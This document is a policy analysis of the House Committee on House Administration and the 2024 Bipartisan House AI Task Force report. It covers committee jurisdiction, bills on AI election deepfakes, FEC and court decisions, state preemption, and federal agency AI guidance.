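# The Committee on House Administration and the 2024 House AI Task Force Report

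## The Committee and the Task Force

The Committee on House Administration ("the Committee") handles federal elections and the internal running of the US House of Representatives. On 17 December 2024 a separate group of 24 House members, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence ("the Task Force"), published a long report meant to guide Congress on AI. The report has no chapter on elections or on Congress's own use of AI, both of which fall to the Committee.

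The report has no chapter on elections, though chapters on other subjects mention them. It also has no chapter on AI inside Congress, but in 2023 and 2024 the Committee held hearings and roundtables on the subject, and the House issued an AI policy for its own offices. The report does have a full chapter on AI in federal agencies, where the Committee has little power.

### What the Committee handles

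House Rule X divides subjects among the standing committees, which continue from one two-year Congress to the next. Bills on a subject go to its committee of jurisdiction, the committee assigned that subject under the rule.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Committee on House Administration* page lists sixteen items under the Committee's jurisdiction. Two concern elections. One covers the election of the President, the Vice President and members of both chambers, along with corrupt practices, contested results and "Federal elections generally". The other covers how House candidates raise, report and use campaign contributions. Most of the remaining items concern House operations: staff employment, office space, travel, parking, the House restaurant, and House Information Resources, which provides computer support to members and committees. The list also includes the Library of Congress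 and the printing of the Congressional Record. Apart from presidential elections, the only item that concerns the executive branch is the "disposition of useless executive papers".

The Committee on House Administration has this odd mixture of duties because Congress formed it by merging ten older committees, some of which had dealt with elections and others with House staff and administration. The merger was part of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19. According to the Committee's *History And Jurisdiction*, its two principal functions are still the oversight of federal elections and the daily operations of the House.

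The Committee writes legislation on federal elections. One of its early actions was a bill to outlaw poll taxes in federal elections, and it played a large part in the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), which provided more than $3 billion for voting equipment, training for election workers and other reforms. If Congress wanted a new federal rule on AI-generated campaign material, for example, the Committee would be an obvious place for the bill to start, though other committees might well have jurisdiction over parts of it.

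The Committee's role in House operations is mostly supervisory. It sets budget authorizations for members and committees and oversees House officers such as the Clerk and the Chief Administrative Officer. It is also responsible for the management of the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Capitol Police and the Architect of the Capitol. These are legislative branch agencies, which serve Congress and do not answer to the President. Technology has been part of the Committee's work since 1971, when the House set up its first central computer service. In the 1990s the Committee helped introduce House email and took a lead role in THOMAS, the website that first let the public follow bills. When AI tools reached congressional offices in 2023, they fell under the Committee's existing responsibility for House technology.

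### Standing committees and task forces

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. If the bill covers several subjects, it goes to several committees, and each considers only the provisions within its jurisdiction. A committee can hold hearings, rewrite the text in a session called a markup, and vote to report the bill to the full House, but most bills end in committee without any action.

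H.R. 3535, a bill of the 119th Congress (2025 to 2026), illustrates the Committee's power to report bills to the House. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 bars foreign nationals from contributing in connection with elections, and the bill would extend that ban to ballot initiatives and referenda. Committee chair Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, reported it to the House, according to the Congressional Record on the Government Publishing Office's GovInfo site. The bill could then wait for a floor vote.

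The Task Force had no comparable authority. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced it on 20 February 2024, and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The group's one task, according to the announcement, was to produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction" (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). The announcement mentions no authority to receive bills, amend them or send them to the floor, and under the House's ordinary procedure those powers belong to committees. A Task Force member who wanted to turn a recommendation into law had to introduce a bill, like any other member, and see which committees received it.

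The task force's 24 members came from 20 House committees, and they heard from more than 100 experts in industry, academia, government and civil society, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). They worked through roundtables and discussions with interested groups. Appendix II of the report lists a panel on deepfakes, which are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that pass for faithful recordings of real people or events. It lists none on elections or Congress's own use of AI. Speakers on the deepfakes panel may have discussed campaigns, since fake recordings of candidates were a common worry in 2024, but the panel's title doesn't show whether they did.

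### One member in common

The Committee had eight Republican and four Democratic members in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024). The Committee on House Administration (2023) announced its Republican members in January 2023, and the bill-tracking site TrackBill lists the full membership.

| | Task Force | Committee, 118th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Obernolte (chair), Issa, Hill, Cloud, Dunn, Cline, Cammack, Franklin, Steel, Burlison, **Lee**, McCormick | Steil (chair), Loudermilk, Griffith, Murphy, Bice, Carey, D'Esposito, **Lee** |
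| Democrats | Lieu (co-chair), Eshoo, Clarke, Foster, Bonamici, Bera, Beyer, Ocasio-Cortez, Stevens, Jacobs, Foushee, Pettersen | Morelle (ranking member), Sewell, Kilmer, Torres |

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, is the only person who served on both the Committee and the Task Force. Michelle Steel of the Task Force and Bryan Steil of the Committee are different people.

Lee chaired the Committee's Subcommittee on Elections, according to *House Administration Committee Adopts Rules and Announces Subcommittees for 118th Congress* (Committee on House Administration, 2023). The Task Force published a report without an elections chapter even though she was a member, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the omission. The members may have disagreed about elections along party lines, thought the subject belonged with the Committee, or run short of time. The membership lists are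 consistent with any of these explanations.

The Committee and the Task Force were less closely linked on Congress's own use of AI. The Committee ran that work largely through its Subcommittee on Modernization. The subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, and senior Democrat, Derek Kilmer, were not on the Task Force, and neither were the Committee's chair, Steil, and ranking member, Joseph Morelle. These four directed the Committee's flash reports, a series of short public reports on AI use in the House and the legislative branch agencies.

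The last flash report of that Congress is dated 20 December 2024, three days after the Task Force published its report. The Committee on House Administration (2024) used it to review two years of its own AI oversight. It never named the Task Force, although it mentioned "task forces" in general among the bipartisan efforts to understand AI. It also said that many experts had advised on how Congress should influence AI, but far fewer on how AI should influence Congress. The Task Force's report fits that description fairly well. Most likely, the Task Force worked on national policy while the Committee worked on tools for the House, with little formal contact between them. Their staff may have talked without leaving a public record.

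In the acknowledgments of a copy of the report that still has a placeholder for a cover, the Task Force thanks a committee on "Oversight and Administration". No House committee had that name. The panel that oversees federal agencies was then called the Committee on Oversight and Accountability, as in the title of its *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025). The phrase could be a slip for that committee or for House Administration, or two entries run together by accident, so it is poor evidence that the Committee on House Administration took part.

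### The shape of the report

The report has fifteen chapters, which cover federal agencies' use of AI, federal preemption of state law (whether national rules should override state ones), data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed AI systems, energy and data centers, small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services. The chapter on content authenticity includes deepfakes, which the Task Force treated mainly as a general problem of telling real material from synthetic content. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that software has wholly or partly made or altered.

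Published descriptions differ on the report's length. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, give 273 pages, while Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, give 253. The report itself is inconsistent about the number of recommendations. Its introduction gives 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, the figures that Iyer and Hendrix quote. Its cover letter and overview list give 85 recommendations, as does the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. A citation of either total is clearer if it names the part of the report the number comes from.

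In *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, a release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, Lieu called the report "only the first step" and admitted that the members did not know what they did not know. The lack of a chapter on a subject is therefore weak evidence that the Task Force thought Congress should leave that subject alone.

### After 2024

According to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, Obernolte said when the report came out that the Task Force's future was still unclear. The 118th Congress ended about two weeks later. By April 2026 Lieu's office was describing him and Obernolte as the "former heads" of the previous Congress's task force. The Committee, as a standing committee, continued into the next Congress. In January 2025 the Committee on House Administration (2025) named Lee, the only person who had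 sat on both bodies, its vice chair and kept her as head of the Elections Subcommittee.

The two former leaders tried to turn their recommendations into law. On 27 April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals that, by their own account, act on many of the report's recommendations. It includes measures on AI standards, research, federal agencies' use of AI, workforce training, and AI-enabled fraud and impersonation. According to GovInfo's record for H.R. 8516, *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to seven committees: Agriculture; Ways and Means; the Judiciary; Science, Space, and Technology; Education and Workforce; Energy and Commerce; and Oversight and Government Reform. House Administration is not among them. Because referral follows a bill's contents, this is a decent sign that the package had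 no substantial provision on federal elections or the House's own operations, subjects that also had no chapters in the report.

Obernolte also moved on to a more ambitious project with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not served on the Task Force. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal framework for governing AI, as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). No committee receives a draft at that stage. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had served on the Task Force, backed the draft and said that it built on the Task Force's work.

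Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It concerns the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Depending on a developer's size, the requirements would include documentation for each model, a risk management plan, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also replace differing state rules with a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. It went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). House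 Administration again had no part in it, which is unsurprising for a bill about AI developers.

Even the committees that do receive AI bills have limited power over what happens next. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven such bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026.

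## Elections in the report and in the Committee

In early 2024, the Task Force's chair, Jay Obernolte, expected elections to be one of the first AI issues Congress would legislate on. In March, a few weeks after Johnson and Jeffries announced the group, he said he hoped Congress could address the short-term threats from AI that year. When a reporter asked for specifics, he named the coming election and the use of AI to spread falsehoods about candidates, which he called "something that could be a threat to people's trust in our democracy", according to Fox News' *House AI task force chair signals push for legislative measures*.

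There is less evidence that his co-chair, Ted Lieu, agreed. In late February Lieu told reporters to expect "a multiyear process with different bills each year", but his quoted remarks do not single out elections. Axios' *Lieu on the House AI working group* (2024) made its own prediction that election bills would come sooner, because lawmakers in both parties worried about how AI might affect them.

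### The election passages

The report's main discussion of elections is two paragraphs on page 144, in the chapter on content authenticity. It starts with the best-known American case, in which thousands of voters received phone calls in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Task Force also mentions faked audio of Donald Trump.

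The robocall case shows that older laws are an awkward fit for this kind of deception. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for false caller ID. The calls displayed a local Democrat's phone number, and the FCC would have had a harder case if they had displayed their real number. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

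The same two paragraphs describe what the federal government already offered election officials. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small agency that gives those officials guidance and grants, had published an AI toolkit for them. States also receive election security grants under HAVA, the 2002 election law.

Later in the chapter, on page 151, the Task Force noted that technology companies had been uneven in adopting the accord they signed in Munich in February 2024. About twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had voluntarily promised to help detect and label deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but the accord contained no penalties. On page 154 the Task Force warned that broad rules on synthetic content could chill political speech, meaning that people might avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the rules.

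Page 154 also refers readers to the civil rights chapter, on pages 78 to 86, for more on electoral speech, but none of that chapter's recommendations concerns campaign speech. They deal with AI in consequential decisions about people and call for human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and notice to those affected. The recommendations on content authenticity are general, such as advice to address demonstrable harms and examine how existing laws apply to them. Appendix IV lists "Election Integrity" among subjects for a future Congress.

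Only some of the report's election material fell within the Committee's jurisdiction. The Election Assistance Commission and the Help America Vote Act grants clearly did, as did any new rule for campaign advertisements, which would normally amend the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main federal law on campaign money and advertising. Robocalls and the duties of technology companies are mostly subjects for the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and new crimes usually go to the Judiciary Committee. The report did not sort its election passages by committee, and although it covered several of the Committee on House Administration's subjects, it made no proposal for the Committee to take up.

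By the time the report came out, Obernolte's list had changed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* listed his urgent concerns for 2025 and 2026 as wider access to AI resources for academics and entrepreneurs, and harms such as sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. The list probably changed partly because the 2024 election had passed. Explicit deepfakes were also easier to agree on, because hardly anyone defends them as political speech.

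### Bills on AI in campaigns

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who later joined the Task Force, introduced a bill on AI in campaign advertising nine months before the group was formed. Her REAL Political Advertisements Act would have amended the 1971 law to require a disclosure statement in political advertisements that used generative AI for "any image or video footage", according to U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3044* (2023). A week before she introduced it, the Republican National Committee had released an advertisement made of AI images that showed imagined disasters in a second Biden term.

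The bill applied to any generated image, even one that could not mislead anyone, such as a harmless background. But its stated purpose covered only images and video, so it would have been poorly suited to the New Hampshire robocall, which was audio. The House referred the bill to the Committee on 2 May 2023, the day Clarke introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB3044* (2023) lists no later action. The Senate referred a matching bill to its Committee on Rules and Administration on 15 May.

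The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would instead forbid anyone to knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. The ban would have covered a fake voice on the telephone. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2023 with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. A candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and could sue for damages. The bill would exempt satire, parody, and news coverage that tells the audience about the doubts over the material.

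Klobuchar had two related bills. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers on political advertisements that AI had substantially generated. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have required the EAC to write voluntary guidelines for election offices on the uses and risks of AI, including cybersecurity and false information about voting. It placed no limits on campaigns. In the House, a bill that gives the EAC a new task falls clearly within the Committee's jurisdiction.

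In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved all three. The vote was unanimous for the EAC guidelines and 9 to 2 for each of the others. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the ban and the disclaimer bill, partly because she thought states should take the lead. In July Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass those two without a recorded vote. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected, and one objection is enough to block that procedure. None of the three became law before the 118th Congress ended.

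The ban returned in the next Congress. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as H.R. 5272 in the House, sponsored by Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and as S. 1213 in the Senate. The ban falls within the Committee's jurisdiction because it concerns federal candidates and campaign communications. As of August, lawmakers had not set a federal baseline for election deepfakes, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

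AI bills in general moved slowly in the 119th Congress. In June 2025 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served on the Task Force, said that members had reintroduced all their earlier proposals but that no committee had taken them up, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). He blamed a crowded calendar in which a government funding bill and President Trump's large tax and spending bill came first.

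Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the Committee in 2023 and 2024. It worked on election legislation, but its Republican majority focused on the American Confidence in Elections Act, which was largely about voter identification, voter rolls and campaign finance. The Committee's AI hearings and roundtables were about tools for Congress. A committee chair decides which bills get a markup, and a Democratic bill regulating political advertising was unlikely to come first under a Republican chair. The EAC guidelines are harder to explain this way, because every Republican on the Senate committee had accepted them.

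Two years later, the Task Force's former leaders had a chance to address elections again in their American Leadership in AI Act. The bill's part on deepfakes strengthens legal remedies for victims, but the summary in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) mentions no provision on elections. A candidate might benefit from the general remedies, depending on how a court applied them, but campaigns would have no new rule to follow.

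### The Federal Election Commission's decision

In 2023, while the bills were pending, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the 1971 law, to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. Such a rule would not need action by Congress. The law already forbids candidates and their agents to fraudulently misrepresent themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. Public Citizen argued that a fabricated video of an opponent does this because it presents the advertiser's words as the opponent's.

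The Committee oversees the FEC and held a hearing with its commissioners in September 2023, while the public could still comment on the petition. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who became FEC chairman the following year, argued that the agency should wait for direction from Congress.

In September 2024 the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law. Under this reading, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses, including AI.

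The decision left the main dispute open. A candidate might run an advertisement under her own name with a fabricated clip of her opponent confessing to a crime. On Public Citizen's reading, she has misrepresented herself as speaking for the opponent. On a narrower reading, she has lied about him but has not pretended to be him, and the law does not cover ordinary lies. The ban also applies mainly to candidates and their agents, so an independent group could run the same clip with less legal risk, unless it used the clip to raise money by fraud. Only Congress can widen the statute, and a House bill to do so would start in the Committee. The FEC lost its quorum at the end of April 2025 and could not issue rules or open investigations for the rest of that year.

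### Labels, bans and free speech

Supporters of federal rules distinguish a false recording from a false claim. Voters know that candidates exaggerate, so they discount what one says about another, but they have more reason to trust a recording of the candidate's own voice. A convincing fake that appears two days before the vote also leaves almost no time for a correction. In May 2024, Rep. Yvette Clarke welcomed an FCC proposal on disclosure in radio and television advertisements and argued that, because Congress had not acted, little was stopping AI content that could mislead voters (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2024). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that supports regulation, has warned that AI could also make it easier to attack election officials and their systems.

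A label seems the mildest remedy because the advertisement can still run. Critics usually object that honest campaigns will comply but anonymous or foreign producers won't, so viewers may come to treat an unlabeled fake as real. A duty as broad as the one in Clarke's bill could also put the same notice on a generated sunset and a generated confession, and voters would learn little from the notice. Supporters can address this second objection by limiting the duty to realistic depictions of a real person saying or doing something that never happened, but that wouldn't stop producers from ignoring the law.

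The free-speech case against these rules draws on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. A majority of the justices refused to treat false statements as automatically outside the First Amendment, and political speech gets the strongest protection. A law against deceptive campaign material also requires officials or judges to decide during a campaign whether something is deceptive, and one candidate will usually gain from the decision.

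After Christopher Kohls published a parody Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that imitated her voice, California passed a law against materially deceptive election content. The law allowed parody only with a label in text as large as the largest text elsewhere in the video. Kohls sued and showed that a label of that size would fill his screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Courts have since permanently blocked the California law and a similar one in Hawaii on First Amendment grounds, Axios reported.

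Defenders of the federal ban reply that it is more careful because it applies only to people who act knowingly and exempts satire without requiring a label. They also point out that the critics' preferred alternatives are slow. A candidate can sue for defamation, but as a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the case will outlast the campaign. The point about timing is fair, but it is less convincing as a constitutional defense, because judges most distrust restrictions like a court order against a video days before an election.

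A narrow disclosure rule is more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclaimers on political advertisements. Those disclaimers tell viewers who paid, however. A statement about how someone made a picture is a different kind of compelled speech, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a rule requiring one. The Task Force's warning on page 154 is therefore a fairly strong argument against broad rules, but a weak one against requiring a short notice on a fabricated recording of a candidate.

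### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI while the law was still unsettled. Axios reported in August 2026 that AI-generated attack ads and other AI campaign content were rampant in the months before the November midterms, and that candidates across the political spectrum were using the technology.

Congress's first law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, took effect in May 2026. It covers intimate images shared without consent, which had appeared in election advertisements aimed at women lawmakers, but it sets no general rule for campaign deepfakes. According to Axios, House Democrats were planning in August 2026 to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the chamber.

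### State laws and federal preemption

By August 2026, 29 states had laws in effect on AI deepfakes in elections, but voters' protection depends on where they live, as Axios observed. Minnesota and Texas ban the deepfakes for a set number of days before a vote, and Maryland bans them all year. The other 26 states require disclosure, in varying detail. Colorado and Utah, for example, can require a notice to name the deepfake's creator and say when and how that person made or edited it.

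Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would probably leave these laws alone. Section 121 would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), the draft would spare state rules on the deployment, distribution or use of AI, along with general laws and common-law remedies such as defamation suits. According to a summary reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, too, the draft does not preempt laws on AI use or deployment. A campaign that runs a fake video, or a consultant who makes one with an existing tool, is using AI rather than developing a model.

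The boundary is less clear for laws that make AI companies build disclosure into their products. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the line between development and deployment as one of the draft's open questions. California, for example, turned to its AI Transparency Act after losing in court. That law, part of which took effect in August 2026, requires disclosures on AI-generated images and does not single out elections. A document from Trahan's office lists part of the law's watermarking rules among the provisions that the draft would displace, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). If that secondhand account is right, the draft would suspend part of the law California turned to while sparing the election laws that courts keep striking down.

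Other federal proposals would have gone further. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee found that an earlier plan to bar enforcement of state AI laws would make election-deepfake laws unenforceable unless they carried criminal penalties. Its examples were laws in Washington and Montana that let candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The National Law Review reported that a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas, which are imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. This could include laws on some election deepfakes.

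State laws face another preemption problem that predates these proposals. The 1971 campaign law overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have often read that clause narrowly, but a campaign for Congress could still argue that a state's deepfake rule does not apply to its advertisements. A new federal disclosure rule in the same law would strengthen that argument. If the Committee marks up such a bill, its members will need to decide whether stricter state laws like Maryland's should still apply in federal races, and write that decision into the bill.

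## AI in federal agencies

The report's first chapter, "Government Use" (pages 1 to 22), is about federal agencies. The Task Force addressed the chapter's ten recommendations to executive agencies, the departments and offices that answer to the President. These agencies decide who gets benefits, visas and contracts, so a person can lose income or legal status because of an AI system's mistake.

### Decisions made with AI's help

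The Task Force accepted "algorithmic-informed" decisions, in which AI supports the official who decides and the agency has proper rules for governing the system. It warned against "algorithmic-based" decisions, in which the system's output effectively determines the outcome. The report's overview confuses the two by advising agencies to be wary of "algorithm-informed" decisions, and Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* repeated that wording. The chapter's version makes more sense, because an agency that avoided every decision informed by software could hardly use AI at all.

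From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human check. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93%. MiDAS ran on fairly simple rules, but a more capable system could do the same damage if nobody checked its results.

Suppose an AI system summarizes 400 pages of medical records for a woman seeking federal disability benefits for a back injury, and flags her claim as weak. An examiner reads the summary and denies the claim. Under the Task Force's approach, she would get a plain-language notice that AI had played a part, a way to appeal, and a review by someone independent of the first decision.

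Federal law already gives disability applicants written reasons and several levels of appeal, so an applicant would mainly gain notice that software was used. If she knows that software summarized her file, she can ask whether the summary left out her surgeon's letter. Without that notice, she may spend the appeal arguing about her back condition instead. Wei (2020) described this problem in automated benefits systems, where people may not know that software influenced a decision and often have no meaningful recourse. The independent reviewer would also need to check the medical records, because someone who reads only the same summary will probably repeat the mistake.

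The distinction between the two kinds of decision depends on how examiners behave. An examiner who has ten minutes for each file and almost always agrees with the system is effectively making algorithmic-based decisions.

### The ten recommendations

Three of the recommendations concern governance. The Task Force recommended an "information and systems-level" approach, which treats AI as part of an agency's wider information technology and builds on existing laws on government data and systems. It also recommended flexible governance, so that agencies can adjust their rules as the technology changes, and using AI to reduce paperwork and bureaucracy.

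The recommendation on public notice would require agencies to disclose AI's role in government functions. Of the ten recommendations, only this one would clearly give agencies a new duty to the people they deal with.

The Task Force advised the government to adopt common AI standards, support the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in writing guidelines for federal AI systems, and improve the cybersecurity of federal systems. Many organizations voluntarily follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The Task Force also encouraged data governance strategies that support AI development. A system built on incomplete disability records, for instance, will tend to reproduce their gaps.

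The last two recommendations concern the workforce. The Task Force found that AI roles and skills were unclear and varied widely across the government. It urged Congress and agencies to work out what staff they need and to support different routes into federal service, including hiring based on tested skills.

The table shows which committees would probably receive a bill on each recommendation, based on the subjects listed in Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* for the 119th Congress.

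| Group | Recommendation | Likely committee and relevant subject |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Take an information and systems-level approach | Oversight (management of government operations) |
| Governance | Support flexible governance | Oversight (management of government operations) |
| Governance | Use AI to reduce administrative burden | Oversight (paperwork reduction) |
| Public notice | Require notice of AI's role | Oversight (public information); Judiciary (administrative procedure) |
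| Standards and security | Adopt AI standards for government use | Oversight (management, procurement); Science (NIST) |
| Standards and security | Support NIST guidelines for federal AI | Science (NIST) |
| Standards and security | Improve federal cybersecurity | Oversight (government operations); Homeland Security (its department's cybersecurity work); Science (NIST) |
| Data | Encourage data governance | Oversight (public information and records) |
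| Workforce | Understand AI workforce needs | Oversight (civil service); Science (NIST) |
| Workforce | Support different routes into service | Oversight (civil service); Science (scholarships, National Science Foundation) |

The Oversight Committee could claim jurisdiction over nine of the ten recommendations, and the Science Committee over five. The Task Force itself assigned work on AI job roles to Science, even though Oversight has jurisdiction over the civil service. It probably did so because NIST already maintains a widely used catalog of cybersecurity job roles. Any recommendation that needs new funding would also depend on the Appropriations Committee.

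### The White House replaces its guidance

The chapter relied on two Biden administration documents. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set out a government-wide AI policy. In memorandum M-24-10, from March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to govern their own AI. By the time the report came out, Donald Trump had won the election on a Republican platform that called for the order's repeal, as Lawfare noted.

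Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but the revocation did not cancel what agencies had done under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179. Section 5 of the new order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to review all actions taken under the old order and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy.

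On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). A companion memo, M-25-22, covers AI purchases. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Agencies must still appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards, write AI strategies and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-21 Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The Federation of American Scientists found similar elements in the old and new memos, but called the new one more flexible and agency-driven. OMB could not abandon the subject because the AI in Government Act of 2020 directs it to give agencies guidance on AI, as the Committee on House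 Administration mentioned in its December 2024 flash report.

Applicants for disability benefits are worse off under OMB's new memo, M-25-21. The earlier memo, M-24-10, required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. OMB left that duty out of the minimum practices in M-25-21, although it kept human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The Task Force's recommendation on public notice therefore lost much of its support in executive policy less than four months after the report came out.

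The remaining safeguards may not apply to her either, because they cover only AI output that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits meets this test, but an agency can conclude that a particular use does not, for example because an examiner weighs the AI summary against other evidence. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, took a similar view in August 2026. It advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. The Task Force wanted AI-supported decisions to come with notice and review, but under the current guidance an agency can skip the extra safeguards on the grounds that AI only supported the decision.

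An appeal also depends on what the agency kept. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. AI material used only for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules, as Will reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026). The summary of the applicant's medical file would probably count as a record, because the examiner relied on it to make a decision. But some AI records are "intermediary", and agencies may destroy those once they have created the next record. If the agency classified the summary as intermediary, the reviewer of her appeal might never see it.

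Other policies have dealt more with what AI systems agencies buy and how fast they adopt them. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and OMB issued instructions that December. According to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a June 2026 presidential memo pressed those agencies to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems.

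Agencies have also begun to use AI in writing regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that critics worry this could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. The notice recommendation could help here too, because the Task Force applied it to government functions in general as well as to decisions about individuals.

### What Congress has enacted

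Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the ten recommendations as a general rule for federal agencies. It came closest on public notice, with the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, which James Comer and Jamie Raskin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Oversight Committee, introduced in March 2024, before the report came out. The bill would have required agencies to notify people when AI meaningfully influenced certain decisions, offer another review through existing appeals, and publish governance charters for high-risk systems, according to Washington Technology's *House Oversight leaders introduce government AI transparency bill* (2024). Under the bill, the disability applicant would have had a good legal claim to notice.

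The Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act would have amended chapter 35 of title 44, the federal information law that the Task Force wanted to build on. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability recommended passing the bill in its report *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), dated 18 December 2024, one day after the Task Force published its own report. The 118th Congress ended without passing the bill.

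In the next Congress, several bills took up parts of the chapter. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, gave their status on 3 August 2026:

- The American Leadership in AI Act, from the Task Force's former leaders, had not moved past introduction. Its provisions on agencies cover AI governance, procurement and security.
- Lieu's Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (H.R. 8819), which would direct NIST to write standards for AI use by agencies and their contractors, had also only been through introduction.
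- Two workforce bills were at the same stage. H.R. 3775 would expand AI training in the executive branch, and H.R. 5351 would fund AI fellowships through the National Science Foundation.
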